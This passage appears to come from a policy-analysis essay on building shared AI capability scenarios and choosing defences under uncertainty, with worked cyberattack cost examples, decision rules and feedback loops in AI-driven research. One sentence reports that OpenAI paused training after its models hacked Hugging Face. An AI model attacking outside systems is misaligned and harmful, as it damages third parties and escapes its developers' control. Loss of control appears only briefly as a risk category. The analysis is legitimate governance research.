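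The calculation also counts only the harm from extra attacks. For ransomware against large organisations, 5,000 additional attempts a year at a 60% success rate add $12 billion in harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the total added harm would be $32 billion.

The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose don't depend on the dollar figures. For hacking, safeguards would become compulsory once a model can complete the 32-step simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To guard against luck, the rule would need a minimum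 rate, such as 5%.

For automated AI research, the threshold they propose is progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year. For biology, they propose no threshold that a company could apply today.

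A scenario can turn any of these thresholds into a deadline. If the country in the invented example required new safeguards once yearly losses reached $100m, it would need them by 2028 on the rapid path, by 2030 on the moderate path, and not before 2031 on the slow path. If defences improved by 20% a year, yearly losses would stay below $100m through 2030 on all three paths. Better defences would not change the dates for a threshold set at level 2 capability, so governments have to decide whether to react to capability or to harm.

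### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and names four risks: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that follow the chapter should model each serious risk they identify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) quotes the code's definition of risk modelling, "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". That definition covers the route to a harm and doesn't require a number. Companies should also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they can do so in figures or in words.

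Under the code, companies define tiers of risk. They also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions.

A company that follows the code therefore produces a rough version of both C(t) and R(C). But each company chooses its own tiers, forecast and risk model. If one reports a low risk for 2028 and another a high one, a regulator can't tell whether they disagree about AI progress or about its dangers, which is the same problem as with Anna's and Ben's growth forecasts.

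### A shared scenario, as in bank stress tests

Bank supervisors fix the scenario so that a bank can't report low losses by assuming a mild recession. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on every bank it tests. In the tests that the European Banking Authority coordinates across the EU, each bank projects its own losses for a recession that the authorities specify, and supervisors check the results. Differences between banks' results have to come from their loans or their models.

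Banks in the European tests must also assume that their lending stays the same, although a real bank would cut back in a recession. This makes the projected losses less realistic but easier to compare. An AI regulator could likewise hold defences at today's level, as long as nobody read the results as a forecast.

Banks are better placed than AI companies to estimate risk from a scenario because their losses appear in their own accounts and they have records of how borrowers behaved in earlier recessions. Harm from AI falls mostly on people outside the company, who may not know which system an attacker used. A new model also adds little danger if attackers can already download one as good, so the shared scenario would have to specify what competitors have released.

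A regulator could still start with one type of attack. It would publish a single scenario, such as level 2 systems available to anyone from 2028 with defences as they are today, and ask each company to estimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. If one company estimated the risk at $40m a year and another at $400m, the regulator could compare their four factors and ask both for evidence on the ones that differed most.

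## Choosing actions across scenarios, with and without probabilities

A government may know what cyberattacks would cost it on each AI capability path, but it has to decide how much to spend on defence before it knows which path AI will follow. It can give each path a probability and pick the option with the best average result, or it can use methods that need no probabilities or introduce them only at the end. Climate researchers long debated which approach suited their scenarios.

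### The climate dispute

The IPCC published its 2000 emissions scenarios, the SRES, without probabilities. It used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, and policymakers couldn't tell whether the top of that range was likely or remote. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, demanded that the experts supply probabilities. Those who agreed with him argued that good decisions depend on probabilities, and that if experts don't provide them, politicians will make up their own to suit their politics.

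Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the SRES, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. On this view, a probability attached to a scenario would be a guess that looked like knowledge.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accept probabilities for many physical quantities. For example, researchers had estimated a distribution for climate sensitivity by comparing simulations with temperatures recorded since 1856. Population, technology and economic growth are harder to assign probabilities to, because they affect one another and may change in ways the past doesn't show. Some researchers had assigned them probabilities and run them through emissions models. Lempert and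 colleagues think such work can show which uncertainties matter most, but they consider it imprudent to base policy on the resulting distributions, since the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

Schneider's later work partly avoided the dispute about the probability of each scenario, P(scenario). *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) estimated how likely different pathways were to lead to dangerous warming, which is P(outcome given scenario). The dispute later resumed over RCP8.5.

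Schneider's side was right that users favor some scenarios even when experts stay neutral. Many had settled on a single scenario from the IPCC's 1992 set as their baseline. But insisting on probabilities can also lead planners to overlook a risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any rated as rarer than once in 100,000 years. New dangers from AI could easily fall outside those limits.

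### Expected loss

In the invented cyberattack example, the country would lose $64.56m over four years on the slow path, $187.12m on the moderate path and $358.56m on the rapid path. Suppose it can do nothing (option A), spend $40m to halve the losses (option B) or spend $100m to remove 90% of them (option C). The table shows each option's price plus the remaining losses.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
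|---|---|---|---|
| A, do nothing | $64.6m | $187.1m | $358.6m |
| B, halve losses | $72.3m | $133.6m | $219.3m |
| C, remove 90% | $106.5m | $118.7m | $135.9m |

A has the lowest loss on the slow path, and C has the lowest on the other two. To choose by expected loss, the country multiplies each figure by the probability of its path, adds up each row and picks the action with the lowest total.

| Probability of slow, moderate, rapid | A | B | C | Choice |
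|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 45%, 15% | $163.8m | $121.9m | $116.4m | C |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | $109.9m | $95.0m | $111.0m | B |

The probabilities in the upper row are close to the averages that the surveyed economists gave their own slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Someone more doubtful about AI progress would buy B.

People can disagree about the probabilities and still agree on what to do. If L is the expected loss with no defence, in millions of dollars, A costs L, B costs 40 + 0.5L and C costs 100 + 0.1L. B is best when L is between $80m and $150m, and C is best above $150m. One adviser might give the three paths probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%, and another 60%, 5% and 35%. Their values of L are $171m and $174m, so both would buy C and don't need to resolve their disagreement first.

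The method treats a dollar lost in a catastrophe like any other dollar. A country that could absorb a loss of $100m but not $350m can instead average a measure of how bad each loss would be, which economists call utility.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. The country first finds the cheapest option on each path. An option's regret on a path is how much more it costs than the cheapest one. The country then picks the option whose largest regret across all paths is smallest.

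| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $68.4m | $222.7m | $222.7m |
| B | $7.7m | $14.8m | $83.4m | $83.4m |
| C | $41.9m | 0 | 0 | $41.9m |

The rule picks C. At worst, the country will have spent about $42m more than it needed to.

This result depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. If the designers leave out the rapid path, the largest regrets are $68.4m for A, $14.8m for B and $41.9m for C, and the rule picks B. A designer who omits a path as too unlikely has made a judgement about probability without writing down a number. The rule gives full weight to every path that stays in the set, even one that nobody thinks has more than a one-in-a-million chance.

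Adding an option can also change the choice, even if nobody would buy the new option. Suppose a cheap security product costs $5m and cuts losses by 80% on the slow path, 20% on the moderate path and 10% on the rapid path. It would cost the country only $17.9m on the slow path, which raises C's regret there to $88.5m, while B's largest regret stays at $83.4m. The new product's largest regret is $191.8m, so it isn't chosen under the rule, but B now ranks above C. Expected loss doesn't have this flaw, because it is calculated separately for each option.

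### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts from the available options and looks for one that does well enough in a wide range of futures. Lempert and colleagues recommend it for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely different inputs are, or how to value the results.

1. List the options and the uncertain inputs.
2. Run a model of each option under many combinations of inputs.
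3. Pick an option that performs acceptably in most of them.
4. Find the conditions in which it performs badly.
5. Look for cheap changes that would protect it, and test it again.
6. Report the weaknesses that remain, and how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify choosing something else.

Suppose the country decides that it can bear a total of $150m. A exceeds this limit on two paths and B on the rapid path, while C stays below it on all three. But C overspends if AI progress is slow. If the moderate path is three times as likely as the rapid one, C has the lowest expected loss as long as the slow path's probability is below about 48%. Officials then need to agree only on whether the probability is above or below that level, not on its exact value.

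Lempert and colleagues describe a climate study in which a chart showed how likely severe damage and a highly variable climate would have to be before policymakers should abandon the proposed strategy.

The analyst still has to judge which model to use, how widely to vary its inputs and what counts as acceptable. With a limit of $100m instead of $150m, C would fail on every path. Lempert and colleagues admit that the method is in many respects more subjective than starting from probabilities. They think starting from probabilities is probably more useful where science can set firm limits on a problem, or where there is little chance to protect against several dangers at once.

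### A few scenarios or thousands

Convergence Analysis, the research group that helped run the Threshold 2030 conference, argues for using scenario planning on the most extreme risks from AI, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, because forecasts are too unreliable for the purpose. One analysis found that Metaculus forecasters only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though another analysis, of different AI questions, found that they did better. In another tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the risk of extinction for months without coming closer to agreement. There are also no past cases from which to estimate how often humanity survives the arrival of very advanced AI.

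The group therefore advises planners to test a strategy in several plausible futures. Few strategies will work in all of them, so planners will often have to ask which futures are more likely. They will then need forecasters again, but to answer a narrower question, like the one about 48%.

Planners should also vary several factors together, because a preference about one can depend on another. Convergence Analysis combines three dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if safety turned out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

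A person can think through nine scenarios, but one study that the group reviews had 14 factors with more than 15 million combinations. Its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce the combinations to four scenarios, so those four are only as reliable as the forecasts, which scenario planning was meant to replace.

A small set of scenarios can also miss the future that matters. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

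*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, compares scenario planning to preparing for a board game by working out the opponent's most likely moves, a plan that is useless once the opponent plays something else. Its example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. China might block chip exports, block the imports that chip factories need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left without staff. That makes 12 combinations. The United States may or may not have built its own factories, stockpiled chips and offered residence to Taiwanese engineers, which raises the number to 96, not counting other governments' responses.

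### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery reverses the usual order by starting with a plan rather than a scenario. Analysts run a model with thousands of different inputs and sort the runs by whether the plan succeeds or fails. They then look for a short description of the failures, which becomes the scenario.

The cyberattack example is small enough to do this by hand. Option B counts as a failure if its total cost exceeds $150m. Attackers get level 1 systems in some year from 2027 to 2030, and level 2 systems in a later year, up to 2031. Defenders reduce the chance of a successful attack by 0%, 10% or 20% a year from 2028. These inputs give 30 runs. The table shows B's total cost for the nine runs in which level 2 systems arrive by 2029.

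| Level 1 from | Level 2 from | No better defences | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | $219m | $189m | $163m |
| 2027 | 2029 | $183m | $156m | $133m |
| 2028 | 2029 | $170m | $144m | $121m |

B fails in six of these nine runs. In the other 21 runs, where level 2 systems arrive in 2030 or later, its total never exceeds $146m. The simple description "level 2 by 2029" therefore covers all six failures, along with three successes. Adding "and defences improve by less than 20% a year" removes two of the successes but also one of the failures. Analysts have to weigh covering more failures against wrongly including more successes.

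With thousands of runs and dozens of inputs, a computer does the search. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs.

The 30 runs show that B can fail even if level 2 systems arrive in 2029, a year later than on the rapid path. From the three original paths alone, an official might conclude that only the most extreme future is dangerous, because B fails on the rapid path and passes on the other two.

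The six failures in 30 runs do not amount to a 20% chance of failure, because nobody has estimated how likely each run is. The same runs could produce a probability if analysts first weighted the inputs by likelihood. Lempert and colleagues explain that an analyst who starts from probabilities turns thousands of random runs into a distribution of outcomes, while one who starts from a policy sorts the same runs into successes and failures.

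Scenario discovery can't replace a shared scenario set, because its scenarios are specific to one plan and one model. Option C doesn't exceed $150m in any of the 30 runs, so the same search for C would produce no scenarios. Two ministries with different plans would get different scenarios and could not compare their results. The method also needs a model that runs quickly and represents the important causes. For example, if the model leaves out a war over Taiwan, the search can't find a scenario that includes one.

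Fixed scenarios don't need a model, so a panel of experts or a minister can use them. They suit comparisons between many users, while scenario discovery suits a user with one plan to test. The two also work well together. Analysts could search for failures first, and designers could then add a path with level 2 systems in 2029 to the shared set.

Sharing has a drawback in both cases. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that if several think tanks plan with versions of the same model, they will tend to fail in the same situations. The same risk applies to a shared scenario set. For example, the climate scenarios that keep warming below 2°C overwhelmingly rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, according to Workman et al. (2021), who propose robust decision making as an alternative. A plan that does well in all of these scenarios may still fail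 if the removal doesn't happen.

### First attempts with AI

These methods have had few applications to AI so far. A series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces them to AI governance researchers. According to the LessWrong proposal, nobody is known to be running such simulations for AI policy.

Mengesha and colleagues tried a simpler version without a computer model. They considered four kinds of crisis: a concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they used three yes-or-no factors, such as whether the harm is intended, to define eight scenarios. They judged whether particular government powers would help in each scenario, how much harm the powers might do to others, and whether anything could replace them.

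The analysis compared several decision rules. One counts the scenarios where a power helps without serious side effects, and another counts only those where the power is decisive, meaning that no other power would work. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before settling how much risk it accepts. The ranking changed when only decisive actions counted. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

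In this small pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, and describes the ranking as tentative. The scenarios have no explicit weights, but counting them weights them equally, so the ranking depends on which scenarios are in the library. The team gives the example of 15 scenarios that the United States once used to plan for national emergencies. Twelve involved terrorism, and the resulting list of powers also skewed toward terrorism.

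In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes another use for a shared library. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file what they would do if one occurred, without having to agree on any probabilities. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts, such as a company that expects an agency to shut down a data centre when the agency has no such plan. Nobody has tested the scheme, and companies may be reluctant to reveal or commit to costly responses.

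### Forecasts and triggers

Sarma and colleagues, who work at the American research organisation RAND, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They advise governments to use the forecasts to structure scenarios, and not to optimise policy around a single date. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could treat the early arrival of such AI in the same way. (Language models drafted most of the review, under the direction of human researchers who checked the text and the citations.)

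The review separates investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only if AI advances quickly or only if it advances slowly. It also examines the common argument that governments should assume fast progress because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any precaution. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since a large enough imagined disaster will outweigh the downsides of any precaution.

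They recommend deciding in advance which observable events should make a government reconsider its assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or the automation of more than half of AI research. They want these events to trigger a review instead of a fixed response, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

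A trigger can be valuable if the government can act on it. Suppose the country buys option B in 2027 and upgrades to C for another $60m if attackers get level 1 systems before 2029. The upgrade takes effect the following year. The country pays $72.3m on the slow path, $136.5m on the moderate path and $149.7m on the rapid path. This plan's largest regret is $17.8m, compared with $41.9m for buying C at the start. Its expected loss is $112.8m under the first set of probabilities and $92.2m under the second, lower in both cases than for A, B or C.

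If the upgrade takes two years instead of one, the largest regret rises to $57m, and buying C at the start is again the better choice under minimax regret. With probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, the expected loss rises to $125.5m, more than for either B or C.

The time available may be short. METR's November 2026 measurements imply that the time horizon doubles about every 110 days, and at that rate a horizon of one working week would grow to three in about six months. The event also has to be visible. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, and *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that where everyone has a reason for secrecy, a warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act. A country that expects to learn of the event late has to pay for more of its defences in advance.

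## When the consequences of AI change the capability path

The capability paths in the examples so far stay the same whatever consequences AI has. On the rapid path in the cyberattack example, attackers get level 2 systems in 2028 and the country's yearly losses triple. Yet no government passes a law and no company delays its next AI system in response, because the designers fixed the path before anyone calculated the losses. The strongest objection to separating scenarios from models is that a fixed path leaves out the ways AI's consequences can affect AI progress. There are at least three: AI can speed up AI research, income from AI can pay for more computing power, and attacks or accidents can lead companies and governments to slow AI development.

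Designers can allow for these effects before they issue a path. For example, a path may be rapid because they expected AI to do much of the research. The difficulty arises for users whose own results would change the path. A British hospital planner can take the path as given, much as a small country does with the world oil price. The US government can't do the same when it considers a tax on AI companies, because the tax would leave them less money for chips. Comparing the economy with and without the tax on a single fixed path would miss that part of the tax's effect.

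### How strong a loop has to be

A simple calculation shows when a loop matters. Suppose that outside causes, such as hiring more researchers, would produce one unit of AI progress by themselves. If each unit of progress causes a further fraction g, the first unit adds g, that addition adds g², and so on:

**total progress = 1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)**

| g | Total progress |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 |
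| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No finite total |

A negative g describes a loop that slows progress, such as a public backlash. When several loops operate at once, their strengths are summed. For example, a research loop of 0.6, a revenue loop of 0.3 and a backlash of −0.2 add up to 0.7, which multiplies progress by 3.3. Ignoring a loop of 0.2 would be a tolerable error. But when g is near 1, a small mistake about it is serious, because raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the resulting progress.

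The formula leaves out the time developers need to train a better system and put it to work. If each round takes a year, a loop of 0.6 produces 2.2 of its eventual 2.5 units within three years. A loop of 1.2 produces a large but finite 5.4 units in that time. For a scenario that ends in 2030, the length of a round can matter as much as g.

It also treats g as constant, although easy improvements run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the training process until the other parts limit further progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of its original level. Another tenfold improvement to the same process cuts it only to 50.5%.

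### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own research, rating the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude did 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but handled none of the measured areas entirely by itself.

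These shares don't show how much faster the research went. If AI does 90% of a job quickly but then waits for a person, the person sets the pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck there.

The best evidence on pace comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled in a year. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of the conclusions matched his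 own. He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

AI progress can accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method could cause a jump like that even if people did all the research. The introduction of reasoning models explains METR's result less well, because METR compared recent progress with a period that already included the early ones.

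Anthropic's judgement of AI's effect on research progress changed within weeks. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. In September the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the first was about the company's expected progress and the second was about a single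 model.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the research loop by multiplying three quantities:

**g = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The last quantity is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when training becomes 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. For g to reach 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

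Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. By the time its models had gained about 16 points, its engineers reported being four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so g is about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make the loop weaker than this estimate. But they also think each extra point has become more valuable, so the average over the whole period may understate the loop's strength today. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

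METR's later measurement allows a rough check. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so algorithms normally supply a little over 40% of progress on the index. If compute kept growing at its old rate while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must have improved about three times as fast as before. By the formula above, that implies a g of nearly 0.7, or just over 0.6 if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures could be too low, because the loop may not have had its full effect yet and the earlier pace already included some help from AI.

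Even if g is below 1 today, it could later rise above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could eventually keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. In his model, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough for this to happen. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that AI gets from each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

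Each return has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, so the historical data hardly favour either answer. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop an acceleration even when both returns exceed 1.

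This affects the choice of linking variable. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate capability, but has to take efficiency from other research. Two scenarios with the same time horizon in 2028 could therefore diverge sharply afterwards if AI research takes far fewer resources in one than in the other.

### Revenue that pays for chips

More capable AI brings in more money, which buys more computing power, which produces more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate because they expect it to be slower. Including it would require five more quantities, among them how much extra income a better model brings.

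The loop is easier to see inside AI companies than in the economy as a whole. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. A model in which only general economic growth funds AI investment would therefore show a weak loop today.

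AI companies also spend mostly investors' money, so their budgets depend more on expected revenue than on current revenue. Good test results can raise spending years before the revenue arrives, and a loss of confidence can cut spending while the systems are still improving. Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. US communities blocked at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

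So far, this loop explains how companies have kept computing power growing rapidly better than it explains the recent acceleration, because METR found that compute growth had not sped up.

### Incidents that lead to pauses

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, but President Trump rejected new rules. Clark reports that more than 1,300 people at AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

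A short pause changes a path very little. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, stopping for 30 days leaves it 17% shorter on every later date than it would have been without the pause. Paused researchers may also keep working on other things, which would make the loss smaller. A lasting limit on computing power would matter much more, because the gap would keep growing.

Nobody has a good estimate of g for this loop, because incidents are rare and a company's response depends on its rivals, its investors and the government. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled covers a period when Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, so such calls alone are weak evidence that progress will slow. But governments can change policy quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model despite its earlier hands-off approach.

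### Models that calculate the path

An integrated model can include such loops directly. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, calculates AI investment, automation and growth together. It also calculates how effective compute is split between training better systems and running more copies of existing ones.

The user still sets many inputs, including:

- how much effective compute full automation requires
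- how easily AI's work can replace people's
- how much research improves chips and algorithms
- how costly it is to expand production quickly
- whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

Much of the disagreement about AI progress is about compute requirements. Two people who run *GATE* with different compute requirements will get different capability paths, just as two people with different private forecasts would. The assumption is explicit in the model, but running the model can't show which value is correct.

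Letting the capability path change within a model can show how beliefs affect progress, which a fixed path cannot. In an optional part of *GATE*, investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and learn over time. If they doubt that automation is close, they may invest less, which delays it. In another option, they can invest too little because others share the benefits of research. But *GATE* has a single planner, rather than rival companies, choosing investment for the whole economy, and it does not include attacks or governments halting training runs.

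The AI Futures Project's model concentrates on the research loop, forecasting when AI will automate coding and how this affects later progress. Tadepalli places it among models that measure all research effort in one unit, which implies that enough weak researchers are equivalent to one brilliant one. In his example, some number of first-year computer science students would, under this assumption, do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, running millions of copies of a mediocre AI system will speed up research less than such a model predicts.

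In models of the research loop, similar assumptions can lead to very different futures. In Tadepalli's model, progress slows when efficiency returns are below 1 and accelerates when they are above it, so returns of 0.95 and 1.05 can produce a slow path and a rapid one. A forecaster who is unsure about that number may reasonably give both extreme paths a high probability and the middle path a low one. Someone who sees only three fixed paths might assume that the middle one is the most likely.

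### Repairing a fixed path

One fix is for the designers to revise the path and the modelers to rerun their model until the path matches the model's results. Suppose the designers' path assumes that AI companies spend $600 billion on chips in 2028, but an economist calculates that companies on this path could afford only $500 billion. The designers lower the path to match, but less capable AI earns less, so the economist's figure falls to $460 billion. After another revision it falls to $444 billion, and it eventually settles at about $433 billion.

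Dividing each correction by the one before it also gives the loop's g, which is 0.4 here. If the corrections grew instead of shrinking, g would be above 1 and the process would never settle.

But another economist's model would produce a different figure, and if each user corrected the path separately, they would no longer all be using the same path. The designers should therefore make the corrections with one published model before they issue the path, and not change it afterward. Climate researchers did something similar when they used a single simple model to convert the emissions behind all four RCPs into concentrations.

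Pauses and new laws are hard to handle this way, because a government either acts or it doesn't. Designers can instead split a path into branches, each with a stated policy response. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as applying existing systems. Governments could follow such a rule in one branch of a scenario and not in another, with the rule described separately, as in the shared policy assumptions of climate research.

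A risk assessor can then calculate how likely each branch is. In the cyberattack example, suppose the moderate path has a 20% chance of a major incident in 2028. If one happens, there is a 50% chance that governments respond by delaying level 2 systems from 2030 to 2031, so the delayed branch has a probability of 10%. The expected loss in 2030 is 0.9 × $108m + 0.1 × $34.56m, or about $101m. Each branch's path stays fixed, but the results now affect which branch occurs.

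Branches also help with a complaint from Sarma and colleagues, that decision-makers can't tell from a forecast such as "a 20 percent chance" whether their actions would change it. But every yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths, so a shared set has room for only one or two such decisions.

The third repair is for a scenario to specify the causes of progress, which are the money spent on chips, the number of researchers and any limits on training. Each model would then calculate the capability path. Climate researchers do something similar when they run Earth system models on emissions instead of concentrations, so that warming can add to the CO₂ in the air.

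The drawback is that the models no longer share a capability path, which the common scenario was meant to provide. Two climate models given the same emissions can end up with different concentrations, so a difference in their warming may come from how they represent either the carbon cycle or the response to CO₂. Models of AI's effects would have the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers disagree so much about how spending turns into capability. Many labour economists and security specialists also have no model of AI research, so they couldn't use the scenario at all.

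A scenario that fixes the causes of AI progress still blocks some feedback loops. If it fixes spending on chips, for example, AI can speed up research, but revenue can't change that spending. Emissions-driven climate runs have the same gap, since their emissions don't fall when floods get worse. Designers therefore have to choose the feedback loop that matters most to their users and let it operate.

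Scenario designers could also publish both the capability path and the spending, staffing and rules behind it. Most users would use the path as given. The few with a model of AI progress could start from the spending, staffing and rules instead, and everyone else could compare their results with the published path to see how much the fixed path leaves out.

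## When a scenario set has to be revised

Every capability path goes out of date, and someone has to decide when to replace it. Climate researchers argued for years about RCP8.5 before they dropped such high emissions from their main set of scenarios. AI scenarios can become outdated within months of publication.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The RCP designers wanted one path near the top of the published range, and RCP8.5 was that path. It also suited climate modellers, because strong warming is easy to tell apart from natural variation.

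Many studies then presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. It was the only one of the four pathways that came from a scenario without climate policy, so researchers compared against it to show what emissions cuts would achieve. Moss and colleagues had warned against this in 2010. The habit continued with SSP5-8.5, a similar pathway in the next round of climate modelling, CMIP6. *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) reports the criticism that people were mistaking a worst case for business as usual.

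The critics focused on coal. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that high-emission scenarios relied on old estimates that overstated how much coal people could profitably mine. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters added in 2020 that RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. They estimated that the policies of the time would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

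Christopher Schwalm and two co-authors defended RCP8.5 the same year. Warming depends roughly on the total CO₂ people have ever emitted, and they found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway. They also considered it the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

If a scenario matches total emissions over 15 years, that is weak evidence that it will match them through 2100. Suppose one path stays at 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year from 2005 to 2020, while another rises steadily from 35 to 45 billion. Both total 600 billion tonnes over that period. If both trends continue, the first path adds another 3,200 billion tonnes by 2100 and the second adds about 5,700 billion.

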